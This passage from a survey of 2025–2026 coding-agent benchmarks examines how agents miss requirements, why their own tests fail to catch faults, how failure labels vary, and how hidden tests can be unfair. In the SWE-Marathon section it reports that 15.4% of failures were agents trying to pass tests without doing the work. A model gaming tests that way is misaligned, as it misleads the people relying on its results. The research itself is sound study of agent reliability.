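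In one of the logs that Cuadron and Gupta traced in detail, an agent met a requirement and later lost it. Request 8 for Cleo, a library for building command-line programs, asked for three decorators, which are markers that a programmer places above a function. Two of them, used alone, had to register the function as a command. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly.

Request 9 asked for the decorators to work when stacked on the same function. Working in a new conversation, the agent looked for existing behaviour to preserve. It found that the decorators had been added in the latest commit (saved change) and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then redesigned the two decorators so that they no longer registered a command when used alone. The new hidden test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed.

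The log shows which decision caused the failure, but the stage at which the agent went wrong is still debatable. The agent misjudged what it had to preserve, which is a planning mistake, and tested only stacked decorators, which is a verification mistake. The benchmark had also removed request 8, which contained the requirement, from the conversation. Five of the other models passed the same request on their first attempts, so this removal did not make failure inevitable.

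### Measuring cascading failure directly

A label such as "depended on another feature that had failed" is a judgement that the failure would not have happened if the other feature had worked. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with three models. Each model attempted the same requests starting from agent-written code in which the previous request had just failed, and from the developers' correct code. The researchers counted only failures of the new request's own tests.

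| Model | Failures on the developers' code | Failures after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are too large to be explained that way. Some technical settings also differed between the two conditions for Fable 5 and Kimi K3, so the earlier mistake may not be the only cause of their differences. These comparisons are still better evidence of cascading failure than a judge's label, because they test the same request with and without the earlier mistake.

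After an early failure, later requests failed more often even when they did not touch the code behind the earlier request. The increase was between 14 and 26 percentage points, although these estimates have wide margins of error. An early failure can therefore spread without the kind of direct dependence that left the booking program's weekly report blank.

### Why the agents' own tests did not catch the errors

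The agents in E2EDevBench did much worse on the tests adapted from the original projects than on tests they wrote themselves. The adapted tests found more faults even though they ran less of the code, on average about 142 lines of each program compared with 156 for the agents' tests. A likely reason is that the agents' tests checked the wrong things, as the test of `overlaps` did in the booking example.

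The problem persists in newer models. In the BOBA runs, agents used a test runner on 97% of requests. Submissions that followed a passing test run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely below the 8.6% rate for all submissions. Of the submissions that failed, 59% had followed a passing run. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents test what they have written instead of what the request required.

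*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes verification more than any of the other studies. The researchers gave 11 models, the newest from early 2026, 100 tasks that required connecting separate services, such as an online shop, a customer database and cloud storage. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 50.7% of the tasks on a single attempt. The researchers reviewed the failures with the help of language models and attributed 52% to insufficient verification, 22% to misunderstanding the environment, 14% to departing from the specification and 12% to execution errors such as malformed commands.

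In one task, GPT-5.2 Codex had to find low-stock products and email an alert. It wrote a script that reported three products when there were six, and it never compared the output with the shop's data. In another task, it sent seven welcome emails and confirmed that they had gone out, but they did not match the required template, and it also failed the test for the number of emails. Kottamasu and colleagues classify the first failure as insufficient verification and the second as a departure from the specification. But the first script also departed from its specification, and checking the emails against the template would have caught the wrong format in the second task.

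The 52% is also broader than its name suggests, because 14 of those percentage points come from agents that stalled without making progress. Getting stuck halfway through a task is a different problem from finishing it without checking the work.

### How labelling rules change the apparent cause

Insufficient verification accounts for 5.7% of failures in E2EDevBench and 52% in APEX-SWE. The tasks and models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from different rules for assigning causes. Every agent that submits a faulty program either missed the fault or chose to submit anyway. An investigator who looks for the first mistake will therefore blame planning or coding, while one who looks for the last chance to prevent the failure will blame verification.

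*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually clear evidence of this effect because it records both a main cause and contributing problems. The benchmark has 20 very large tasks, such as writing a C compiler or rebuilding a workplace chat service, with time limits of two to ten hours. Desai, Hu and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and all solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

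For ten of the tasks, GPT-5.5 read the logs of failed attempts and assigned a main cause from a list of 14. A fixed rule then reduced these to five categories. If a log showed cheating, for example, that category took priority over everything else. After excluding crashes of the test system and unclear cases, 526 failures remained:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Implementation failure | 41.6% |
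| Ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Tried to pass the tests without doing the work | 15.4% |
| Stopped too early | 7.6% |
| Poor self-verification | 4.0% |

Poor self-verification is the smallest category and accounts for almost none of the failures, but GPT-5.5 also flagged some weakness in the agent's checking in 524 of the 526. That count isn't very informative, since a problem present in almost every failed attempt can't explain why one failed differently from another. Desai and colleagues do not say how often it appeared in successful attempts.

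One of the 21 failures under poor self-verification came from a task to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. The agent's own test script reported 34,212 passes and no failures. The official tests also included cases that should have been rejected, which the agent's script had silently accepted. A reviewer could reasonably call this an implementation failure, because the interpreter did not do everything the task required.

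The five categories also do not separate most requirement errors from other failures. "Implementation failure" combines unfinished functions with wrong algorithms and code that does not compile, and the study gives no separate count of missing features.

Labels from language models add further uncertainty. In an earlier round of their study, Cuadron and Gupta had two models label the same 275 failures, and the models chose the same label for only 55%. They often described the same events but labeled them differently. In E2EDevBench, people revised the labels, which should have removed some errors. But reviewers who start from a model's suggestion may keep it in borderline cases, and Zeng and colleagues do not report how often independent reviewers agreed on the causes. Desai and colleagues relied on one model and did not measure agreement.

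Cuadron and Gupta used an experiment to test more directly whether missing feedback causes failures. They told five models only that verification had failed and gave them one chance to make repairs. The models fixed between 29% and 45% of their failures, so missing feedback was only part of the problem. In the remaining cases, the agents may not have known what to look for, or they may have misunderstood the request in the first place.

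### Why a smaller share of omissions may not mean fewer omissions

Absent features make up a third of the failures in E2EDevBench, and missed requirements make up a seventh in BOBA. These shares depend on what else can go wrong, so comparing them cannot establish whether newer models leave out less. Agents in E2EDevBench build programs from nothing and have no earlier features to break, whereas broken features are the largest group of agent mistakes in BOBA. If those failures, the suspected benchmark faults and the unlabelled cases are excluded, missed requirements make up 39% of the remaining BOBA failures.

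The share of failures in each category can also change with the type of task, even when the models stay the same. Kottamasu and colleagues gave their 11 models a second set of 100 tasks, which involved finding and fixing faults in existing software. Insufficient verification fell from 52% of failures to 28%, and the largest category became poor handling of information such as long error logs. The models were no better at checking their work on these tasks, and their best score was lower, at 31.7%.

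A rate, the number of omissions divided by the number of requirements or requests, is more useful. In the E2EDevBench runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, absent features come to roughly 12% of all requirements. In BOBA, the first round of labels gives 674 missed requirements in 55,545 requests, or 1.2%. The difference between these rates does not measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the first is per line of a requirements document and the second is per request to change an existing program.

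It is fairer to compare models that attempted the same BOBA requests. Missed requirements were 9% of the failures for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra had twice as many failures, so it missed about 42 requirements, compared with about 21 for Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, four months before Opus 5.5, missed about 148 in almost the same number of requests, a rate of 2.7% compared with 0.4% for Opus 5.5. The second round of labelling would change these counts somewhat, but probably not enough to close the sevenfold gap between the two Opus models.

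## Hidden-test benchmarks: how often models build the whole program

A model that rarely misses a requirement in BOBA, such as Claude Opus 5.5, may still often fail to build a complete new program, because all the requirements must work at once. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure this directly. In these benchmarks, an agent starts with an empty folder, and its program counts as complete only if it passes every hidden test.

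By this measure, the strongest models of late 2026 build most mid-sized programs completely. In RealBench, where models wrote code in 2025 without running it, the best model passed about 19% of the tests on average.

### E2E-SWE

Ding and colleagues at Meta based their 186 tasks on public projects in 11 programming languages. The projects include parsers, databases, developer tools and network software. The median project has about 7,400 lines of code in 46 files. The median specification has about 17,000 characters, and the median task has 38 hidden tests.

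For each task, an engineer working with a language model wrote the tests first and then a specification to match. The tests check only the program's external behaviour, and the agent chooses the internal design. Every behaviour they check must appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention.

The agent works offline for up to four hours. The evaluators then copy its files to a fresh environment, install the program with the agent's own script and run the tests. A program that works only because of leftovers from the agent's session therefore fails.

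Each of the 13 models attempted every task four times. The table shows pass@1 and three measurements explained below, two about reasoning and one about copied code.

| Model | Programs complete (pass@1) | Turn with the most reasoning (median) | Share of all reasoning in that turn | Programs with over half their code matching the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 4 | 28% | 25 |
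| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 2 | 52% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 3 | 17% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 8 | 26% | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8% | 4 | 15% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 6 | 19% | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 4 | 44% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 12 | 21% | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 3 | 56% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 18 | 24% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 68 | 8% | 0 |
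| GLM-5.2 | 22.2% | 12 | 27% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 6 | 34% | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 all came out in 2026, and the share of complete programs tripled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Even results from the beginning of the year are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

The models usually wrote fewer lines than the original projects had, especially for large projects. But a program's length was not strongly related to whether it passed, so a short program is not good evidence of missing features.

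### More reasoning and early planning

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Ding and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at several settings, and both completed more programs with each increase from "low" to "xhigh". Opus 4.8 did no better at "max", the highest setting, than at "xhigh". Since only the setting changed between a model's runs, some failures at the lower settings must have come from too little reasoning rather than a lack of ability.

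For 11 of the 13 models, the longest stretch of reasoning typically came within the first 12 turns, out of dozens or hundreds. Claude Fable 5 did about half of its reasoning in a single turn, usually the second. Ding and colleagues think the agents reason early because they have the full specification from the start and no existing code to explore, so they plan the whole program before writing it.

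This makes the early plan important. Zeng and colleagues traced over half of the unmet requirements in their study to planning. But a long early plan doesn't guarantee a high rank. Kimi K3 concentrated its reasoning more than any other model and came ninth, while GPT-5.6 Sol came third with much shorter planning turns.

### Did the models remember the original programs?

The original projects are public, so the models may have seen their code in training. To check for copying, Ding and colleagues slid a window of 12 tokens along each generated program and calculated the share of these 12-token sequences that also appeared in the original:

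containment = |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|

Here *G* is the collection of sequences in the generated code and *R* is the collection in the original code. A score of 100% means that every sequence in the generated code also occurs in the original.

Three Claude models exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 programs each, with highest scores of around 98%. This is strong evidence of memorised code, but the memorisation did not help the models much. Claude Opus 5 completed these programs 9.6 percentage points more often than other programs, Opus 4.8 completed them 5.3 points more often, and Fable 5 did slightly worse on them. With groups this small, chance alone could produce such differences. Even if the largest difference is real, excluding the 25 heavily matching programs would lower Opus 5's overall score by only about one point.

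GPT-5.6 Sol completed 61.2% of the programs without ever scoring above 15% for containment, so a model can do well without copying. However, the containment check cannot detect every kind of memory, because a model might remember how a well-known program handles an unusual case and reproduce that behaviour in entirely new code.

### Zero2Repo: failures that were nearly complete

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 17 programs in six languages. Each agent received a requirements document and an "interface contract" that fixed the names, inputs and outputs the tests would use. An agent that named a function `reserve` when the contract specified `book` would therefore be breaking an explicit requirement.

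The researchers compared 18 pairs of model and harness, with one attempt per program and a two-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 15 of the 17 programs in the Codex harness and 12 in another harness. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 in OpenCode and 11 in another harness. Some of the difference between harnesses may be chance, since each program was attempted only once per pair, but it is large enough that a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

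The first 11 programs come from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, and the researchers expect lower scores on unfamiliar programs. Across all 18 pairs, agents completed 51% of attempts on these 11 programs and 31% on the other six, which fits that expectation, but the six may also be harder.

There were 306 attempts in total:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 134 |
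| Failed, but passed at least 90% of the tests | 95 |
| Failed and passed under 90% | 26 |
| Reached the two-hour limit | 28 |
| Ended without submitting | 19 |
| Stopped when reasoning reached the token limit | 3 |
| Interrupted during the hidden tests | 1 |

Of the 121 failures with a full verdict, 95 were fairly close to passing. GPT-6 Astra failed two programs in Codex. One passed 505 of 507 tests, and the other passed 308 of 320.

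A gap of this size usually doesn't mean that a core function is missing. For example, one task is a parser for TOML, a configuration file format. The parser's specification lets the caller choose how to convert decimal numbers, but whole numbers must not go through the same converter. A program that sends both through that converter has the feature but gets one of its rules wrong, like the booking program that refused bookings of exactly two hours.

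The 17 requirements documents list 138 main features, or about eight per program, and each program has about 340 tests. If the tests were spread evenly over the features, a program missing one feature would fail about 12% of the tests. Eighty of the failed submissions passed at least 95%, so most of these probably had all the main features but got details wrong.

Yang and colleagues did not trace individual failed tests to their causes, so this is an inference. The tests may also be spread unevenly across features. If only one test in fifty covered the weekly report, a booking program without the report could still score 98%. The percentage also doesn't show how much a fault matters, since a serious one such as the `overlaps` placeholder could cause very few tests to fail.

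Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could close the remaining gap by checking their programs against the specification before submitting, but this may be difficult. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), six agents wrote complete test suites for 165 open-source applications, using only the specifications. The researchers then planted faults that broke specific requirements. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents caught under 40%. Yet programs that the same agents built from the same specifications passed up to 93% of the reference tests. On average, 88% of the agents' own tests were valid, so the agents mostly understood the specifications, but their tests were too weak to expose many of the violations.

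### Why 51 failed attempts had no full verdict

The other 51 failures are harder to interpret. In most of them, the agent ran out of time or ended the session without creating the one-line file that marks a submission, though the instructions warned that ending the session did not count as submitting. The evaluators never ran the hidden tests on these programs, so nobody knows how many requirements they met.

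Five of the 18 pairs account for 45 of these attempts, and the seven highest-ranked pairs have none. In the clearest case, Qwen3.8 Max submitted six programs that all passed every test, ran out of time on ten others, and ended one session without submitting. Its score of 6 out of 17 therefore reflects slow work and is not evidence of missing features.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a program has *n* requirements and a model meets each one with probability *p*, regardless of what happens to the others. The probability that it meets all of them is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*<sup>*n*</sup>:

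| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 10 | All of 38 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

A model that gets 99 requirements in 100 right would complete only about a third of programs with 100 requirements.

The middle column uses the median number of hidden tests in E2E-SWE. If each test stood for one independent requirement, Claude Opus 5's score of 67.7% would correspond to meeting 99.0% of requirements, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's 11.7% to meeting 94.5%. A difference of under five points on single requirements would then produce the whole spread between the best and worst models.

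Real requirements are not independent, and this made a large difference in the Zero2Repo results. Running in Codex, GPT-6 Astra failed 14 of 5,791 tests across the 17 programs, or 0.24%. If each test had failed independently at that rate, the model would have completed about eight programs. It completed 15, because all 14 failures were in two programs. Failures can cluster this way because one mistake can fail several tests of the same behaviour, and because some programs are harder than others.

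Dependence between components has a similar effect. Suppose ten requirements all rely on one storage component, which works in 90% of attempts, and nothing else goes wrong. Each requirement then has a 90% chance of being met. The formula predicts that 35% of programs will be complete (0.9<sup>10</sup>), but 90% will be, and the other 10% will meet none of the requirements.

When requirements depend on a shared component, their failures cluster. For the same average share of requirements met, more programs are complete when failures cluster than when they are independent. But the average may be lower, because one broken component causes several requirements to fail, a cascading failure that Cuadron and Gupta measured.

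Meeting one requirement can also make another less likely to be met. An agent with a time limit may finish one feature at the expense of another, or break an old feature while adding a new one. If each of *n* requirements is met with probability *p* and nothing else is known, the chance of meeting them all can be anywhere from 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative, up to *p*. For 100 requirements at 99% each, the range is 0% to 99%. The number of complete programs therefore cannot be worked out from the average share of tests passed.

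### Do low scores come from faulty tasks?

A hidden test can be unfair, either because it checks something the specification never mentioned or because it accepts only one of several reasonable behaviours. In an all-or-nothing benchmark, a single unfair test can make a task practically impossible. If 1% of tests were unfair and were spread randomly across programs, about 32% of programs with 38 tests would have at least one. That is as large as the share of programs that Claude Opus 5 failed to complete.

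Audits of two earlier benchmarks, both cited by Ding and colleagues, give the worry some basis. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix problems in existing projects. OpenAI examined 138 of its tasks that models kept failing and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it suggests that the tasks left unsolved on an old benchmark can be a poor measure of what models cannot do. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark, the hidden tests had rejected reasonable solutions in 24.0% of 789 attempts.

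The closest comparison for whole programs is NL2Repo-Bench, which has 104 Python tasks and grades each new program with the original project's tests. Ding and colleagues ran their 13 models on it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 7.7% of these programs, compared with 61.2% in E2E-SWE. Claude Opus 5 did best with 22.1%, and 11 of the 13 models scored between 7.7% and 14.4%.

The NL2Repo-Bench programs do not seem harder than those in E2E-SWE. Their median size is reportedly between 1,500 and 4,000 lines, well below the E2E-SWE median, and 12 of the 13 models wrote less output per attempt on them. Ding and colleagues conclude that incomplete specifications and overly strict tests may make many of the tasks effectively unsolvable. This is plausible because a project's own tests can be closely tied to its original code. However, they did not report a task-by-task audit, so the share of failures caused by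 faulty tasks is unknown.

Before E2E-SWE's final evaluation, language models compared each specification with its tests, then examined failures from real attempts to see whether the program or the test was at fault. Another agent repaired the faults they found. After the evaluation, Claude Opus 5 reviewed the failures from one full run of each of four models, 744 attempts in total. It attributed at least one failure to the task in 29 attempts (3.9%). Ignoring those failures would have turned 16 attempts (2.2%) into successes.

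On this evidence, faulty tasks explain few of the failures in E2E-SWE. The judge was one of the four models under review, so it may have shared some of the misunderstandings behind the programs it judged. Ding and colleagues note that it could also err in the other direction, by calling a test unfair because it overlooked a requirement elsewhere in the specification. Either kind of error would have to be very common to explain most of the failures.

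When models failed because a requirement was unclear, the repair process could clarify it, which may have made the benchmark easier. Few customers' specifications go through a similar process, so the scores probably overstate how often a model would complete a program from the first draft of a specification.

Tests can also be too lenient, so Yang and colleagues planted faults in working programs and checked that the hidden tests rejected them. They also tried empty programs and forbidden shortcuts. Their reviews found that one set of tests accepted a program that broke a stated rule against reading or writing files, and they fixed those tests before release.

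### Programs without a complete written specification

In ProgramBench and MirrorCode, the agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. It has documentation and can run the original any number of times, so it can discover requirements by trying inputs and checking the results. It may therefore fail because it never discovered a requirement, rather than because it ignored one in a specification.

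Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard built ProgramBench, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The benchmark has 200 tasks. *ProgramBench original results* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 10 May 2026, on which Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first. The model completed none of the programs, but it passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks.

In the MirrorCode benchmark, models rebuild 25 programs, including data tools, interpreters and cryptographic software. The research group Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and describes it in *MirrorCode*. A rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Claude Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Failed attempts typically passed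 90% or more of the tests.

The same model scored 0% on one benchmark and 56% on the other. The benchmarks use different programs and also give the agent different amounts of help. On average, MirrorCode hides only 34% of its tests, and the agent can check its program against the rest at any time. Its budgets are also very large, with one attempt lasting 19 days and costing $2,600. Feedback from the visible tests probably explains part of the gap, since agents are weak at writing such tests themselves.

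Import AI (2026) quotes a higher figure from the MirrorCode paper: 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt, and four more had an attempt that scored over 99%. This figure counts the best result from many attempts, so it does not measure how often a customer would receive a complete program.

One of the near-perfect results was gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for studying evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI reasonably describes this result as near-perfect. An all-or-nothing score counts it as a failure, which is also reasonable but does not show that almost everything works.

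### Results for the newest models

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, updated on 3 December 2026, includes Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which neither E2E-SWE nor Zero2Repo tested. In this benchmark, agents build web applications from descriptions of less than a page. One example is a social network where people post short messages, follow each other and search for users. Another AI agent operates the finished application in a browser, and a second model reviews each failure against screenshots and other records.

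Each application has 20 to 60 tests. A test might involve logging in, creating a record and finding it again, and it passes only if every step succeeds. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, passing an average of 83.5% of tests, compared with 75.3% for the earlier Fable 5. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 78.6%, about one percentage point more than GPT-6 Astra.

These figures are not comparable with pass@1, because an application that passes 83% of its tests counts as a failure in E2E-SWE. Vals AI reports that no model consistently delivers applications that pass every test. Fable 5.2's applications failed about one test in six on average. That is a much larger share than the strongest pairs failed in Zero2Repo, although each test here covers several steps and the descriptions are far shorter.

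Results also depend on the kind of program requested. Most programs in E2E-SWE and Zero2Repo are familiar tools with precise rules for inputs and outputs. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents from plain-language requirements, and found that none came close to meeting them. One recurring fault was overfitting, in which the new agent handled the examples its builder had seen but failed on other cases covered by the same requirement.

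## Experiments that change the specification

A benchmark usually gives each program one specification. If an agent leaves out a feature such as a weekly report, researchers can't tell from its score whether a better specification would have prevented the omission. To find out, they have to give the same model two versions of a program's specification and apply the same checks to both results.

The versions can differ in four ways that are easy to confuse. In the specification for the meeting-room program, two extra pages about the company's offices would add length but no requirements. Rules for catering, parking and guest passes would add requirements. Changing "at most two hours" to "reasonably short" would make one requirement vague, and deleting the two-hour limit would leave information out. Real documents often mix these changes, since a larger program has more requirements and takes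 more words to describe.

For recent models building whole programs, missing information has the strongest evidence behind it, and length alone has the weakest.

### The number of requirements

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list. The task involved no code, and each word counted as one instruction. The list grew from 10 words to 500. When it had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

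*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes different ways in which the models' accuracy fell as the number of instructions grew. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost accuracy fastest at the start. On long lists of instructions, most errors were omissions.

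The exact limits are already out of date because newer models did better in a 2026 rerun, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Including a word is far easier than building a feature, so neither test can show how many features a model can handle.

Kutomanov's own experiment gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and a list of equal-sized rules, each replacing one word with another. Across 642,430 replacements, the model could handle 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. The amount of text to replace therefore mattered as well as the number of rules. The experiment tested only one older model on a task without code, but it separated the number of rules from their difficulty, which few other studies do.

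*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules in different formats and positions. According to Kutomanov, by 80 rules almost every answer from every model broke at least one rule. Small error rates add up over 80 rules even if the rules have no effect on each other, so it is more useful to ask whether each rule becomes harder to follow when others are present.

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) added between one and six style rules to each of 500 short Python problems. The rules included a maximum line length, a licence notice and indentation with spaces. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the line-length rule 99% of the time when it was the only rule and 20% of the time alongside the other five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%.

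They also tried to predict how often a model would follow all six rules by multiplying the success rates for the individual rules. The predictions were off by 31 percentage points on average when those rates were measured with one rule at a time, but by only one point when they were measured with all six rules present. Most of the unexpected loss therefore came from individual rules becoming harder to follow when the other rules were present.

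Some rules may make others harder to satisfy. A licence notice, for example, can add long lines that break a line-length rule. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension and conflict between instructions were an important reason why performance fell as they added more instructions. Harada and colleagues chose rules that a program could satisfy together, but such rules can still interfere with each other.

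The share of functions that passed the original tests stayed fairly stable as Harada and colleagues added style rules, so the added rules reduced compliance with the style rules far more than they reduced correctness. Reasoning models also did better than similar models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 went through the instructions one by one in its reasoning before it wrote any code.

How well agents follow requirements also depends on the kind of requirement. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) gave coding agents a series of requests, along with rules about the code and how they should work. The agents followed isolated rules, such as where to put a file, almost perfectly, but did much worse on rules that needed continuous planning and coordination across the project. Over time, they also followed rules in the repository's policy files better than rules in the user's messages.

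These code experiments varied style rules and working constraints. None gradually increased the number of features requested for a single program, which would be the most direct test of whether a longer list of requirements leads to missing features.

### Length without extra requirements

In most experiments on input length, researchers hide a fact in a long text and ask the model to find it. In NoLiMa, one of several that Kutomanov reviews, the question and the fact share no important words, so the model has to connect them by meaning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of the 13 models fell below half of their short-text accuracy. Another experiment found that models used information at the beginning or end of an input more reliably than information in the middle. Neither experiment used code, and the models tested are now old.

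Few program specifications are that long. The median specification in E2E-SWE is roughly 4,000 tokens, assuming four characters per token. But an agent's input also includes the code it has written, the files it has opened and its test output, so a short specification can end up far back in a long input. Experiments that change only the specification do not measure the effect of this.

Having more items to track can make a model fail even if the input doesn't get longer. Kutomanov describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates and had to report the latest value of each item. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two items but scored below 5% with 46, although the inputs were the same length.

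A longer input can also help. In another experiment that Kutomanov reviews, models received requirements scattered through a long conversation about images. Repeating all the requirements at the end made the input longer, but the share that the models followed rose by 22.3 percentage points. The models could meet many of the requirements once these appeared together, so part of the problem had been finding or retrieving them.

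*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) kept a set of short programming tasks fixed and added up to three instructions about the output format, the role the model should play and the urgency of the request. Across 27 combinations, the pass rates of GPT-4.1 and its smaller version varied by only six or seven percentage points, while GPT-4o's ranged from 75.0% to 87.8%. The extra instructions did not always lower the score, so an older model's results can change with the surrounding text without getting steadily worse. However, the additions were small, and each task asked for only one function, so the experiment did not test whether models omit features from a list.

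### Vague wording

Requirements engineers use the term *requirement smell* for wording that may signal a defect, such as an ambiguous phrase or a weak verb. In *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) introduced such defects into the requirements for four games: a dice game, Snake, the brick-breaking game Arkanoid and the Italian card game Scopa. The games had 74 requirements in total.

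GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote each game in Java from a skeleton that fixed the classes and method names. The researchers prepared a clean version of each specification and four versions with progressively more defects. Each model wrote five programs from every version, and tests checked each requirement separately.

The average pass rate often fell. GPT-4o dropped from 72.5% to 57.5% on Scopa between the clean version and the one with the most defects. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 64.3% to 52.9% on Snake and from 88.0% to 77.6% on the dice game. But both models stayed above 88% on every version of Arkanoid, and DeepSeek-V3's pass rate on Scopa did not decline consistently.

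None of the correlations between the number of defects and the pass rate was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and none could have been, because each had only five points. Five points can be ordered in 120 ways, so even a perfect decline has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. DeepSeek-V3 had a perfect decline in two games, and neither was significant. The result is therefore not evidence that vagueness is harmless, and the study is too small to estimate its effect well.

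Some of the rewordings also removed information. One replaced the number of points needed to win with points "sufficient to win". In another, the rule that the player with the most points wins became "one player shall be the winner". A model can't recover the deleted details from the reworded requirement itself, but it may be able to infer them from other requirements or from similar games in its training data.

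With the clean specifications, the models made a different kind of error: when several requirements described different conditions for the same function, they sometimes built only some of them. In the dice game, this happened with related rules about scoring and ending the game, and in Scopa with rules about multiple rounds. Similarly, `book` in the booking program must refuse both overlapping bookings and bookings longer than two hours. A model could write the first check and leave out the second, and the function would still look complete.

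Such partial merging could explain some omissions in much larger programs, because one function often has to satisfy several lines of a specification. Villamizar and colleagues didn't vary how many requirements shared a function, so they can't separate this cause from the order of the requirements or the structure of the skeleton. A simple test would compare two versions with the same rules, one with a shared function and the other with separate functions.

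Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, found much larger effects from unclear descriptions, but in single Python functions. They used GPT-4 to rewrite the tasks in two standard benchmarks so that each description became incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers checked the new versions. The table gives pass@1 for the four largest of their seven models on one of the two, HumanEval:

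| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 71.3% | 48.8% | 44.5% | 9.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.0% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 4.9% |

One task in the other benchmark was originally to calculate the volume of a triangular prism. Without the word "triangular" in the description, the model wrote a function that took the base area as an input. When the description was reworded to refer to a three-sided form stretched across a distance, the model calculated only the area of a triangle.

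Some of these failures are not requirement errors. The tests still checked the original meaning, so a program could follow a reasonable reading of the new description and fail. No program can satisfy a description that contradicts itself. The rewording may also have lowered scores by stopping models from recognising tasks they had seen in training.

The drops are probably larger than in the four games because each task consists of little more than one requirement, so damage to it affects the whole task. In a game specification, many requirements were undamaged and the skeleton supplied extra clues.

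The wrong programs usually had no obvious sign that they were wrong. When the descriptions were contradictory, 95% of GPT-4's programs for HumanEval ran without errors. Larbi and colleagues also asked the models to classify descriptions as clear or unclear. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.47. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had no customer to question in the test.

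### Missing information

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files, and can question the client without limit. It then builds the program without further help. The program counts as a success only if it passes every acceptance test.

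The researchers gave two models the same tasks under three conditions: the initial request alone, the request with a chance to ask questions, and the complete requirements from the start. The last column below gives the models' scores on separate questions about what the client wanted.

| Model | Information | Programs complete | Requirements met | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Initial request only | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
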